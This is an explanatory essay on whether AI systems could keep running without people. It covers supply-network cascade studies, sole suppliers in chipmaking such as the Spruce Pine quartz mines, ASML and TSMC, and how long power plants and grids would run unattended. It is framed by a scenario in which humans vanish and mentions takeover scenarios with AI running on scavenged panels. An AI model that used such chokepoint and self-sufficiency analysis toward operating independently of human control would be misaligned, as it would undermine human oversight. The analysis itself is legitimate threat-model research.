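Suppose the glassworks has enough sand for 60 days and enough backup power for one. If the quarry closes today, the glassworks stops on day 60. If the power station also closes on day 20, the glassworks stops on day 21, even though it still has sand. If repairs end an outage before the buffer runs out, the outage does not reach the next node.

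Dependency loops make late repairs much less useful. Power stations, for example, need spare parts, and the makers of those parts need power. In the food-web procedure, the members of such a loop can stay listed as alive indefinitely. But when the inputs are essential, the failure of any one member eventually stops all the others.

An industrial model needs a separate rule for restarting nodes, because the ecologists' procedure only deletes them. Suppose a power station has 30 days of spare parts, and the factory that makes those parts runs on the station's electricity and has just lost its crew. The station keeps running if a new crew reaches the factory on day 20. By day 40 the station has shut down, so the factory has no power to make the parts that the station needs to restart. The delay has made a temporary loss permanent, unless somebody brings in power or parts from outside.

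Network scientists study such cases as *interdependent networks*, the subject of a well-known 2010 paper by Buldyrev and colleagues. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives the example of power cuts that bring down the internet, which then causes further power cuts. It also describes a loop in which AI systems control the water supply that cools data centres, and those data centres run AI systems, so a failure in either can disrupt the other.

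### Thirty-two companies in Hungary

*Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (Diem, Borsos and colleagues, 2021) applies rules like these to a whole country. It reconstructs Hungary's 2017 supply network of 91,595 companies from value-added tax records, which show who sold how much to whom. The simulation closes each company in turn, passes the missing deliveries on to its customers and the missing orders back to its suppliers, and continues through the network until nothing more changes. A company's *economic systemic risk index* is the share of national output lost by the end of its simulation.

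Their rule for essential inputs was that a company that makes physical things needs every physical input but can partly cope without services, while a service company can partly cope with the loss of any input. They also assumed that a supplier with a small market share is easier to replace.

If any one of 32 companies closed, and no other company took over its purchases and sales, about 23 percent of the country's output would be affected. Only 165 companies would each affect more than 1 percent. The 32 include energy companies, manufacturers and machinery repairers. Some are small, and the largest is roughly 10,000 times the size of the smallest.

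These very different companies all score the same because of a loop in the supply chain. About two-thirds of the 32 supply one another with things they can't do without, so when one fails they all fail, and the damage is the same whichever goes first. The remaining third are the small companies, which supply the loop. They are dangerous only because of whom they sell to, and a second supplier for the same product would remove much of the danger.

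The 23 percent figure depends on which inputs are classified as essential, and Diem and colleagues decided this by broad industry, without examining individual factories. When they made every input essential, 66 companies scored about 42 percent each, and when they made every input non-essential, the top group vanished. The group's membership is also unstable, since 12 of its 32 companies had not been in it a year earlier. *Inferring supply networks from mobile phone data* (2021) found a similar plateau, with 65 high-risk firms in a national network, most scoring about 21 percent. This supports the general shape of the result, though the study used the same index and so shares its assumptions.

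The Hungarian study also shows that coarse maps can mislead. Diem and colleagues applied three shocks of equal total size to the makers of electronic components, one spread evenly and two concentrated on a single company each. The industries that suffered differed greatly from one shock to another. Two companies picked at random from that sector have a 56 percent chance of having no type of input in common. A map of the AI industry with one node called "technicians" would hide differences within that group in the same way.

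The index would need a few changes before it could be used for AI. It counts orders lost by suppliers, but a mine that has lost its customers can still dig, and only shortages matter for the machines' survival. It also measures national output rather than whether computing continues. *ESRIcascade.jl* (Devetak and Klimek, 2026) describes software that can already follow shortages alone, reduce a company to part of its capacity, and weight losses by something other than output, such as jobs. The software also cut the time to score 100,000 companies from 16 hours to 7 minutes, so researchers can rerun a large network many times with different guesses about what is essential. A harder problem is that Diem and colleagues held labour fixed, so their model cannot show what happens when a crew is removed. They also had no data on imports, which would leave a large gap in any map of AI's supply chain.

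### When customers look for a new supplier

The Hungarian index accounts for replacement only roughly, through market shares. Rolf, Inoue and Lang (2026), in *Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network*, simulated the search for replacements. Their map of the global car industry, from a commercial database, has about 77,000 firms and 197,000 supply links.

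Each step of the simulation represents a week. A firm that has lost a supplier contacts three possible replacements, which accept only if they have spare capacity, on average about a quarter of what they already deliver. The firm can keep searching while its stocks last, typically three to ten weeks. If it runs out of stock or candidates, it fails, and its customers then have to start searching.

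The size of a simulated cascade depends heavily on which firms count as possible replacements for a failed supplier. An earlier model accepted any firm that shared some product with the supplier, which on this map gives the typical lost product about 31,000 candidates. But a customer may buy only a few of a supplier's products. Bosch's Korean subsidiary, for example, offers 101 products, and only two of them appear in the database on its link to Beijing Hyundai, both engine electronics. Rolf and colleagues required a product similar to the lost one, which cut the number of candidates to about 830. More importantly, it left 7 percent of lost products with ten candidates or fewer. When one well-connected supplier failed, the stricter rule raised the average cascade from 3 or 4 firms to around 16.

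In a second experiment, they removed between 1 and 100 suppliers at random, with 5,000 runs for each number. Removing up to five suppliers usually caused at most three further firms to fail, although some sets of five or fewer caused as many as 99 further failures on average. The median was 43 further failures after 10 removals and 189 after 100. In those largest cascades, 61 percent of the firms that failed were not direct customers of the suppliers removed at the start, so a company that checked only its own suppliers would have missed most of the danger.

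Although 189 firms are a tiny share of the industry, the network had lost a median of 54 percent of its supply capacity by the end of the simulated year. Few of the suppliers removed at random were hubs, but 94 percent of the firms that failed one step later were among the best-connected tenth. A large firm has many suppliers, so a random failure is likely to affect one of them. Counting firms greatly understates the lost capacity here, which is the same problem ecologists have when they count species but are concerned with a service.

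Rolf and colleagues acknowledge that a firm removed from their model never comes back, a weakness that affects the 54 percent in particular. They note that some of the later losses would not occur if failed firms resumed work before their customers' stocks ran out. The model also counts a customer as failed as soon as it has no candidate suppliers left, even if it still has stock. In a scenario based on the 2011 earthquake in Japan, the five main Japanese carmakers were lost for good in at least 94 percent of runs. The real earthquake halted production at all the major Japanese carmakers, and the country's vehicle output in April 2011 was about 80 percent below normal, but the carmakers began to resume production in the middle of that month.

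The product data are also incomplete. The database names the product on only 6 percent of links, so Rolf and colleagues drew the rest at random from each supplier's catalogue. The stricter rule enlarged the cascades by a factor of 1.2 to 18, depending on how they filled the gaps and how similar a replacement had to be. They consider the direction of the effect established but its size uncertain, which seems right.

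The earthquake itself provides some evidence that cascades matter outside simulations. Carvalho and colleagues, cited by Rolf and colleagues, estimated that the earthquake lowered Japan's growth over the following year by 0.47 percentage points, and that it would have lowered growth by 0.21 points without supply links to the disaster area. An earlier simulation by Inoue and Todo put losses at undamaged firms alone at 2.3 percent of GDP, according to Devetak and Klimek. This figure and the growth estimate measure different things, but the higher simulated loss is consistent with real managers finding ways around shortages that simulated ones can't, since the simulation did not let firms form new supply links.

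The missing recovery is less of a fault when modelling AI without people, because in Cotra's plague nobody comes back to reopen the factory. Only the AI systems are left to look for a new supplier, and they could plausibly compare catalogues and place orders. Refitting a factory to make a different part takes physical work, so a modeller would have to decide for each replacement whether it needs such work or only a decision.

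### A single score for the AI industry

None of these studies is about AI. The *AI Industrial Vulnerability Index* is, and it starts from the assumption that every input is needed at once. Pirrone, Fricano and Fazio (2025), in *Quantifying Systemic Vulnerability in the Foundation Model Industry*, took this from the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. They give the makers of leading AI models five inputs: computing, energy, capital, talent and data. Each has a strength *F* between 0 and 1 and a weight *α*, and the weights add up to 1:

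index = 1 − (*F*₁^*α*₁ × *F*₂^*α*₂ × *F*₃^*α*₃ × *F*₄^*α*₄ × *F*₅^*α*₅)

If any one strength is zero, the product is zero and the index reaches its maximum of 1, whatever the other strengths are. When all the strengths are above zero, a shortage has a smaller effect than it would under the essential-input rule. Energy has a weight of 0.3, so halving its strength lowers the product by 19 percent, whereas a factory that gets half of an essential input makes half as much.

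With data up to November 2025, the index came to 0.82, mainly because of energy and computing. With equal weights throughout, it came to 0.55. (The paper's sub-scores and formula give 0.81 and 0.59, so the totals seem to contain small errors.) Pirrone and colleagues read both results as high vulnerability. When they left out their two least certain measurements, the strength of the energy supply fell to exactly zero and the index rose to 1. Taken literally, this means the industry could produce nothing, yet it had just released seven leading models in three months. They regard the result as strengthening their case, but the formula seems more likely to be at fault. It gives energy the worst possible score whenever AI's energy use grows faster than the world's energy production, which is a reason to expect slower growth rather than a standstill.

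"Talent" in the index means elite researchers, conference papers and patents. If all the researchers left, companies would struggle to make new models, but the existing ones would run as before. The index leaves out the electricians and chip-plant technicians, whose absence would stop the existing models. So it is about whether people can keep building better AI, and has little bearing on how long AI could keep running without people.

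### Thirteen thousand documents

A cascade model needs a network, and the most detailed public one for AI companies appeared in November 2026. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) began with 36 major model developers. They searched Google for each developer's deals and partnerships, month by month from November 2022, and saved the news articles, press releases and company blogs they found. A language model read each document twice and listed every relationship in it, recording the two parties, the direction, the type (such as provision, investment or partnership) and the supporting passage. The dataset covers more than 13,000 documents and about 9,700 organisations.

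They checked 50 entries by hand against the sources. Forty-five were right on every point checked, one had the wrong status, and the sources for the other four were no longer accessible. This suggests that the links in the dataset are mostly accurate, but it doesn't measure how many links are missing.

Cen and colleagues removed organisations with fewer than three mentions, which left 4,520. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most links, and the best-connected tenth of companies account for 80 percent of all link strength. When organisations are ranked instead by a measure of how far upstream they are, the chip manufacturer TSMC comes first, followed mostly by other chip and computing suppliers, and government agencies are near the bottom.

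To find chokepoints, they divided the network into clusters of organisations that deal mostly with one another, then counted each organisation's links to other clusters. In the chips and computing part of the network, Nvidia has the most such links, with 165, followed by AMD with 48. They conclude that the network is sensitive to the failure of companies that link clusters, but they did not simulate any failures.

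A bridge between clusters also differs from an essential input. The Hungarian study found small companies that could bring down a quarter of the economy because of one or two customers. Such a company would have few links in this dataset and might be missing from it, since few journalists write about the only maker of a certain valve. The links reflect publicity as much as supply. Thirty-five documents from April 2026 mention Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, while about 80 percent of the links in any month rest on a single document.

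For a removal experiment, the more serious gaps are in what the dataset records about each link. It omits the quantities delivered and, apart from a label for one-sided dependency, whether the customer could use another supplier. It also omits stocks and repair times, so a cascade simulated on it would give the order of failures but not their timing. Its nodes are organisations, and Cen and colleagues dropped individual people from their analysis, so an experiment could remove TSMC but could not test the loss of the people who service its machines.

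Better records of who supplies whom would help only partly. The Hungarian value-added tax data are far more complete, but the United States, home to most of the companies at the centre of the AI map, is the only OECD country without such a tax and so has no equivalent records. Tax records also don't show how long a plant can run without its maintenance staff. The method Pichler and colleagues used for inputs might work better, because it needs only people who know the plant. They could say whether production would continue if a given crew stayed away for two months or two years.

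## Which people and plants does making AI chips depend on?

An AI accelerator starts as quartz and metal ores and reaches a server cabinet after months of processing on several continents. Machines already do most of the carrying, melting and printing. People mostly set up, troubleshoot and repair the machines. At a few steps, only one company has staff who know how to do this.

### From quartz to a bare wafer

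A chip starts as a *wafer*, a thin disc of very pure silicon. Smelters make silicon by heating ordinary quartz with carbon. China produces 87 percent of the world's supply, according to Akimitsu (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*. Chemical plants purify the silicon. Wafer makers then melt it at over 1,400°C, slowly draw out a single large crystal and saw it into wafers. Five companies make 90 percent of all wafers.

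The silicon melts in a crucible that is also made of quartz, but of a far purer kind, because impurities in the crucible would seep into the crystal. Crucibles wear out quickly, often after a single crystal, and without them a wafer maker can't make wafers, however much silicon it has. According to Semiconductor Digest, they are the real constraint. Two companies, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, mine the right quartz at Spruce Pine, a North Carolina town of about 2,000 people, and supply about 95 percent of it. Mining Weekly's *North Carolina quartz mine owner says Helene damage was minimal* gives a figure of over 80 percent for commercial high-purity quartz, which may be a broader category.

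Adding capacity takes years, even at an existing mine. In April 2023, Sibelco announced a $200 million project to double its Spruce Pine capacity, which it expected to finish in 2025. It planned a second, larger expansion for 2024 to 2027.

The finished accelerator also contains metals such as copper, tin, tantalum and gold. *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains* (Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger, 2025) reports that Nvidia obtained its tantalum, tin and gold from 259 companies. Such disclosures mostly list smelters and refiners, and many more mines probably supply them.

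Mines vary widely in how much human labour they use. The Gabriela Mistral copper mine in Chile has run driverless haul trucks since 2008. Rio Tinto supervises driverless trucks and trains at its iron ore mines in Western Australia from a control centre in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. By contrast, much of central Africa's tin and tantalum comes from miners who dig with hand tools. Even the most automated mines need people on site to prepare the blasting, repair the trucks and change their tyres.

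AI uses only a small part of what most of these mines produce. Van de Graaf (2025), in *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race*, cites estimates that data centres could account for 2 percent of world demand for copper and silicon by 2030, and more than 10 percent of demand for gallium. Counting every copper miner would therefore greatly overstate the number of people AI depends on.

### The machines that print the circuits

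In a chip factory, or *fab*, lithography machines print circuit patterns onto the wafer with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML makes every EUV machine in commercial use. Inside each one, a laser vaporises 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second to produce the light. The lasers come from Trumpf and the mirrors from Zeiss, both German companies.

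ASML's *2025 Annual Report* lists more than 44,000 full-time-equivalent employees and 5,100 suppliers, so a single node on a supply map can stand for thousands of companies. Early in 2026, ASML proposed a net cut of around 1,700 positions, affecting engineers and managers, but Evertiq (2026) reports that it expected manufacturing and customer support to keep growing. This suggests that jobs in those two areas are the hardest for ASML to do without.

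Customer support is a large part of the work because these machines need a lot of attention on site. The newest model arrives in about 250 crates, and about 250 engineers need roughly six months to install it.

Replacing ASML would take much longer than building a mine or a fab. ASML and its partners worked on EUV for about two decades before chipmakers used it for large-scale production in 2019. By 2025, a team in Shenzhen with former ASML engineers and a finished example to copy had built a prototype that could produce EUV light but had not yet made working chips.

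### What people do in an automated fab

Taiwan makes 92 percent of the most advanced processor chips, nearly all of them at TSMC. The company has more than 90,000 employees, according to TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Average Pay Reaches US$136,000 a Year*. TSMC's *Letter to Shareholders* reports that the company made 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025. Most of those products have nothing to do with AI, but a fab that made only AI chips could not shrink its staff in proportion, because it would still need people who know how to repair each kind of machine, however few wafers the machine processes.

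Making an advanced chip takes more than a thousand steps over about three months, and on a normal day nobody needs to touch a wafer. Small vehicles on tracks under the ceiling carry the wafers in sealed boxes of up to 25, and software controls where each box goes next. A robot arm loads the wafers into a machine, which runs a stored recipe while sensors record temperatures, pressures and gas flows.

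People become essential when something drifts or breaks. Suppose measurements after step 600 show too many defects near the edges of the wafers. The cause might be a worn seal, a contaminated chemical, or a slight misalignment 200 steps earlier that only now matters. Process engineers look for the cause by comparing records and running test wafers. Equipment technicians then open the machine, clean or replace the part, and check that the machine is fit for production. For the most complicated machines, the manufacturer's field-service engineers do much of this work, and many are based permanently near their customers' fabs.

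AI already helps with diagnosis, the first half of the job. ASML says its support engineers use AI to diagnose machines in the field, which makes preventive maintenance more efficient. Because diagnosis relies heavily on data, AI could plausibly take over most of it well before robots can take apart a vacuum chamber without contaminating it.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how long a fab might run if all these people left. Suppose each machine runs for 30 days on average before it needs a person, and stops at random. If ten identical machines can perform a step, the first stops after about 3 days, half have stopped after about 21, and the last stops after about 88. If only two machines can perform it, both have stopped after 45 days on average. Every chip has to pass through every step, so production ends when any step loses its last machine. A wafer that entered the fab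 on the day the crew left would need three months to complete all the steps, so it would probably never be finished.

In the closest real case, a chipmaker lost only some of the people it depended on. In October 2022, new US export rules led American equipment makers to withdraw staff from the Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC, which continued to make chips. A fab can evidently keep running without outside engineers, at least if its own engineers remain and can learn some of the outsiders' work.

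### Memory, packaging and the finished server

For AI work, the processor needs very fast memory beside it. This *high-bandwidth memory* consists of stacked memory chips, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all of it. *Advanced packaging* then joins the processor and the memory stacks on a thin base with dense wiring. TSMC does about 90 percent of this work. One bad joint can ruin a package of good chips, so packaging plants need the same kinds of engineers as fabs.

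Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn mount the finished packages on circuit boards and assemble the boards into cabinets. One of Nvidia's 72-GPU cabinets contains about 5,000 copper cables, and workers do much of the assembly by hand. This step may well need more workers per accelerator than lithography, but its workers are easier to replace because several companies do the same job and new staff can learn much of it in weeks.

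### Skill that nobody has written down

A fab's recipes, drawings and manuals don't contain everything its engineers know. An experienced technician may recognise a failing pump by its sound, or know that one machine behaves differently after cleaning. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this *tacit knowledge*, knowledge that people can use but can't fully put into words. Intel has long copied its successful fabs in every possible detail, down to the layout of pipes, because changing nothing is safest when engineers don't know exactly why a process works.

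TSMC's fabs abroad are a test of how well this knowledge can be transferred. The company announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. In July 2023 it postponed production to 2025, saying that too few local workers knew how to install the equipment, and it sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. It had also sent American recruits to Taiwan for months of training. In 2024 about half of the site's 2,200 employees were from Taiwan. Large-scale production began at the end of that year, and TSMC reported that the share of working chips was comparable to that at its fabs in Taiwan.

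Other problems, including a dispute with the construction unions, contributed to the delay. TSMC's fab in Kumamoto, Japan, took less than three years from groundbreaking to production, although it makes older kinds of chip in a region that already had a large chip industry. In both countries, people who already had the knowledge brought it with them. Neither case shows whether newcomers could have started a leading fab from the documents alone.

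TSMC's management remains unwilling to let others run its process. On a call in October 2026, analysts asked its chairman, C. C. Wei, about talks to use capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory. According to *台积电法说会*, 张's Chinese-language record of the call, Wei said that various arrangements were possible but that TSMC had to operate the plant. This is consistent with the process depending on TSMC's own staff, but the company also has trade secrets to protect.

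AI could probably acquire technicians' tacit knowledge eventually. Sensors already record much of what a technician would notice, and an AI system could learn from the logs of thousands of past faults. But logs leave out whatever nobody measured, such as how firmly to tighten a fitting. An AI system would have to learn that by practicing on real machines, where mistakes would be expensive.

### How few suppliers are there?

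Akimitsu measures the concentration of each step with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which antitrust authorities use. It adds up the squares of all suppliers' market shares and multiplies the sum by 10,000, so a market with one supplier scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same result:

| Step | Largest share | Score | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
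|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Gallium production | China, 99% | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | top firm, about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Chip-design software | top three, 74% | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| Cloud computing | top three, 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Use of leading AI models | top firm, 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |

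The chipmaking steps and minerals in the upper rows are much more concentrated than the bottom two rows, which are mostly what public debate about monopoly in AI concerns. Some scores measure concentration among companies and others among countries, so comparing them requires care. The Chinese government could halt nearly all gallium exports with one order, but a fire at one Chinese refinery would leave the others running. Either a government order or a disaster at its main site would be dangerous for ASML.

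Supply of a material can also be highly concentrated without the material being scarce in nature. Akimitsu finds that refining is usually more concentrated than mining, and that reserves in the ground are the least concentrated of all. For example, China mines 69 percent of the world's rare earths but processes 90 percent. Refineries can recover gallium as a by-product of making aluminium, so other countries could produce it if they built the equipment.

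The difficulty is that new fabs take a long time to build. In October 2026 TSMC had nearly 25 building projects under way and announced another fab in Tainan, its main base for making such chips. Production there is due in the first half of 2028, about a year and a half after the announcement. The first Arizona fab took about four and a half years from announcement to production. All these schedules depend on equipment makers, builders and trained staff being available.

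### When supplies stopped

Predictions of chip shortages have often been wrong. TechInsights' *The Iran War's Helium disconnect* compared the chip market nine to twelve months after past disasters with its five-year trend. Average prices were 1 percent above the trend, and unit sales were half a percent above it. TechInsights concludes that supply-chain managers prevented any real shortage. But world averages can hide severe local losses, and none of these disasters removed a sole supplier for long.

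The 2024 stoppage at Spruce Pine came close to doing so. Both quartz companies, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, shut down before Hurricane Helene arrived in late September; The Quartz Corp stopped on the 26th. The storm destroyed roads and cut off power, but the mines and plants suffered only minor damage. Sibelco resumed production about two weeks later, as ABC News' *North Carolina maker of high-purity quartz back operating post-Helene* reported. The Quartz Corp restarted gradually and expected to return to normal within weeks, even with up to a quarter of its workforce helping the local community.

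The Quartz Corp (2024) also had stocks of finished product, as well as raw quartz in Norway, where it purifies the material. SemiAnalysis estimated that the wafer makers GlobalWafers and Siltronic had about three months of inventory and SUMCO had eight, according to Carolina Journal. Those figures cover inventory of all kinds, so they only roughly indicate how long the quartz would have lasted. No chip output was lost, but the stoppage lasted only two weeks, much less than the estimated three months of inventory. If the flood had wrecked the processing plants, rebuilding might have taken as long as Sibelco's two-year expansion, and the stocks would have run out first.

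The loss of Ukrainian neon in 2022 lasted much longer. Older deep-ultraviolet lithography machines, which even the most advanced fabs need for many steps, use lasers filled mostly with neon. Globaia mistakenly places the neon in EUV lasers, an error that would send a simulated cascade to the wrong machine. Two companies, Ingas and Cryoin, made 45 to 54 percent of the world's chip-grade neon, according to TechCentral's *Neon gas crisis threatens world's chip supplies* (2022). Both had stopped production by 11 March.

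Nobody outside the industry knew how much neon chipmakers had in stock. Tom's Hardware cites a Deutsche Bank estimate of three to four weeks' supply on average. The consultancy Techcet thought the largest fabs could manage for two months or more but that many others could not, according to PC Gamer's *Major chipmakers could weather neon shortages as result of war in Ukraine*. On either estimate, production should have suffered by summer if nothing else had changed, but no major chipmaker halted production for lack of neon, and worldwide chip sales rose slightly that year.

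An earlier price shock had helped chipmakers prepare. When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, neon prices rose by over 600 percent, according to USITC, the US trade commission. ETCentric's *Pandemic Prepared Chipmakers for New Scarcity Due to War* reports that this led chipmakers to look for other suppliers. After the 2022 invasion, laser makers found ways to use 25 to 70 percent less neon and fabs recycled more of it, according to SPIE, the optics society. Food-web researchers call this kind of adaptation rewiring, and it meant the stocks only had to last until people had found new sources and reduced demand.

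The largest test is still under way. The war with Iran has cut off helium from Qatar, which supplied about 30 percent of the world's total. Chipmakers use the gas to carry heat away from wafers. Taiwan looked especially exposed because nearly 88 percent of its rare-gas imports came from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). Russia restricted its helium exports in April, and China temporarily banned exports in July. The United States had little backup supply because it had finished selling its national helium reserve in 2024 (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*).

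Experts disagreed about the danger. In April, Oxford Economics saw no immediate threat to production in *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (2026). In June, Kara warned in *Helium Supply Shock and Semiconductor Volatility* (2026) that East Asian fabs had used up almost all of their 60-to-90-day buffers. Some helium in transit was also lost, because liquid helium slowly boils and containers stranded by the closure of the Strait of Hormuz had to vent the gas.

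By November, however, there was no sign of widespread closures. A chemist interviewed for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) had not heard of any company shutting a plant, although one American chipmaker said one of its three suppliers was rationing deliveries. TSMC's revenue rose 16 percent from the second quarter to the third, and its profit reached a record, according to Euronews' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). By July, the United States was each country's largest source of helium in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to Wang's *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (2026).

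Price explains part of this resilience. Akimitsu notes that when an input makes up a small share of a product's cost, even a large rise in the input's price hardly affects that cost. If helium were 0.1 percent of the cost of a chip, tripling its price would add only 0.2 percent. Chipmakers can therefore outbid almost anyone, and Fortune (2026) reported that the helium industry supplies critical users, such as chipmakers and hospitals, first. Chipmakers seem robust partly because other customers go without, so they would lose this protection if the entire supply disappeared.

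Governments can restrict supply on purpose, as China has done with gallium and germanium. It began requiring export licences for both metals in August 2023. Its recorded exports fell to zero that month and then partly recovered as officials approved applications. In December 2024 it banned exports of both to the United States, and in November 2025 it suspended the ban for a year. Prices outside China rose sharply. Buyers had stocked up before the licence requirement took effect, but few companies disclose how much they hold. In 2023 the US government had a strategic stock of germanium but none of gallium.

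No leading maker of AI chips is known to have stopped production because of these controls. One reason is that the processors are mostly silicon, while gallium matters more in power supplies and the lasers of optical links. Another is that most of the world could still apply for licences. So the controls are stronger evidence that one country can raise prices than they are that AI chip production could survive without gallium.

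In all of these cases, people were available to solve the problem. Buyers called other suppliers, engineers adjusted lasers, and crews cleared roads in North Carolina. Without them, the stocks would have kept running down, so the neon case doesn't show that a fab with two months of stock can survive any loss of neon.

Chipmakers had much less time to react when they lost electricity in February 2021, after a severe freeze in Texas led the city of Austin to cut power to fabs belonging to Samsung, NXP and Infineon. Stocks of wafers and gases could not keep the fabs running, because a large fab uses far more power than its emergency generators can supply. Power returned within days, but NXP did not resume initial operations until 11 March, and Samsung did not get back to normal until about the end of March. Infineon expected to reach its previous output only in June. Samsung reported that the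 shutdown had affected about 71,000 wafers, and NXP lost about a month of production.

Restarting the fabs accounted for more of the long recovery than the loss of electricity did. Staff had to bring the clean rooms back to the right temperature and humidity, check the pipes, sort out the ruined wafers and test each machine before reusing it. The freeze worsened an existing shortage of car chips, but worldwide chip sales still grew by about a quarter in 2021 because most fabs were elsewhere. If the same outage hit TSMC's most advanced fabs, their customers would have few alternatives.

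After a strong earthquake struck Taiwan on 3 April 2024, TSMC had more than 70 percent of its machines running again within ten hours, which suggests how much an intact site and a full staff can speed up recovery.

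## How long would power and data centres run without people?

If everyone who works on AI's infrastructure disappeared today, most AI systems would probably stop within days because the electricity would go off. The chips could last for years if they still had power. The evidence on how long chips last is fairly good, but estimates of how long an unattended power grid would run are mostly informed guesses.

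### What grid operators do

A power grid stores very little electricity, so supply has to match demand from second to second. The current completes 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America, in step with the large spinning generators. If demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and this frequency falls, and it rises if supply exceeds demand. Generators disconnect automatically when the frequency strays too far, because running at the wrong speed can damage them.

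Automatic controls make the first corrections within seconds. Control-room staff plan which plants will run the next day, route power around broken lines and, in an emergency, choose which areas to cut off. They also manage voltage, which tends to rise on long lines that carry little power, so low demand can be as hard to manage as high demand. In May 2020, during Britain's lockdown, the national grid operator paid the Sizewell B nuclear plant to run at half power.

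Balancing a grid takes few people. In the spring of 2020, New York's grid operator had more than 30 volunteers live in trailers at its two control centres so that they wouldn't catch Covid. They would have been hard to replace, since operators need a licence and long training. But power-plant staff and line crews across the state kept working too, so the episode is weak evidence of how long a grid could run without those workers.

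### How long would each kind of plant last?

Nobody has tested how long a large power grid would run unattended. The most direct public estimates come from two articles about zombie attacks, one from The Straight Dope, a question-and-answer column, and one from National Geographic.

Coal plants would probably stop first. A plant may have weeks of coal in its yard, but people drive the bulldozers that push it onto the conveyors, and the bunkers beside the boiler usually hold less than a day's supply. Crews also clear blockages and remove ash. National Geographic estimates that fossil-fuel plants would shut down within 24 hours without a continuous supply of fuel.

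That may be too pessimistic for gas, which arrives by pipeline. According to The Straight Dope, a gas turbine has fuel for as long as the pipeline has enough pressure. Compressor stations maintain that pressure, and many run by remote control. A large modern gas plant has only a few dozen staff, who respond to alarms, treat the water and replace filters. Without them, the plant could plausibly run for days or even weeks before a fault shut it down, with nobody there to restart it.

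A nuclear reactor needs new fuel only every 18 to 24 months, yet the plant employs several hundred people to test safety equipment, repair pumps and valves, and watch the reactor around the clock. Unattended, the reactor would stop before it ran out of fuel, because its protection system shuts it down automatically after many kinds of fault. Loss of the grid is one of them, so the reactor would probably not outlast the other power plants on its grid. Even after shutdown, the fuel gives off enough heat to need cooling, which without grid power depends on generators with roughly a week's supply of diesel.

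Hydroelectric plants have simpler machinery, and operators run many of them remotely, but crews still visit to clear debris from the water intakes and service the turbines. The Straight Dope estimates that most plants in good condition would last days or weeks unattended, although their reservoirs often hold enough water for weeks or months.

Wind and solar farms need no fuel deliveries. Technicians service a wind turbine a few times a year, and remote operators reset it after minor faults, so the turbines on an abandoned wind farm would stop one by one over weeks and months. Solar panels typically lose about half a percent of their output per year. The inverters that turn their direct current into alternating current wear out sooner, often after 10 to 15 years, and batteries age at a similar pace. Most inverters match the voltage and frequency of an existing grid and stop when it fails.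 To run alone, a solar farm needs batteries and *grid-forming* inverters, which set the voltage and frequency themselves. With both, a small site could plausibly run for years, which is why some takeover scenarios have AI continuing to run on scavenged panels.

Without people, a typical grid would probably fail within hours or days, even if some of its plants could run for longer. If the coal plants trip on the first day, the remaining plants have to carry their load immediately, or the grid has to cut off some customers. A grid that runs almost entirely on hydropower might last for weeks.

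### Texas and Spain

*How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* (Crump, 2022) describes how the winter storm that led to the Austin fab shutdowns of February 2021 raised demand for heating across Texas while disabling power plants that weren't protected against freezing. Early on 15 February, the grid's frequency fell below 59.4 hertz, and generators would have begun to disconnect if it had stayed there for nine minutes. Operators ordered utilities to cut off customers, and the frequency recovered after about four and a half minutes. Automatic equipment would have started cutting off customers at 59.3 hertz, but the frequency stopped falling just above that, so human decisions probably saved the grid. Software with access to the same switches could have made those decisions faster.

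Some of the power cuts made the shortage worse because utilities unknowingly cut electricity to gas wells and compressors, which reduced the fuel supply to gas-fired power plants.

On 28 April 2025 the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed completely, and 55 million people lost power, according to Bialek (2026). At 12:32:57, generators near Granada producing 355 megawatts disconnected, and another 1,655 megawatts disconnected over the next 20 seconds, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Many of those generators had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each loss pushed it up and caused more generators to disconnect to avoid damage. Automatic equipment began to cut off customers, but this could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. By 12:33:24 the whole grid was dead, according to the timeline in *2025 Iberian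 Peninsula blackout*.

Spain could have lowered the voltage with its *shunt reactors*, large coils that reduce voltage when connected to the grid. About 58 percent of their capacity was connected at 12:32, but staff had to switch them by hand and could not connect the rest in time. ENTSO-E lists this among several causes of the blackout, along with renewable plants that did not adjust to changes in voltage. The EPRI Journal (2025) notes that blackouts usually develop over tens of seconds or minutes, while this one took as little as five seconds. People can't do much in that time, but better automation would have helped.

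An unattended grid might face a similar danger. If homes, offices and factories used much less electricity, the lines would carry less power and the voltage would tend to rise. How quickly this happened would depend on how much equipment people had left switched on.

### Restarting a dead grid

Most large power plants need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and controls have to run before the generator does. Nuclear, coal and combined-cycle gas plants usually can't restart without outside power (CleanTechnica, 2025). After a total blackout, operators therefore need a *black start*, which begins with plants that can start on their own.

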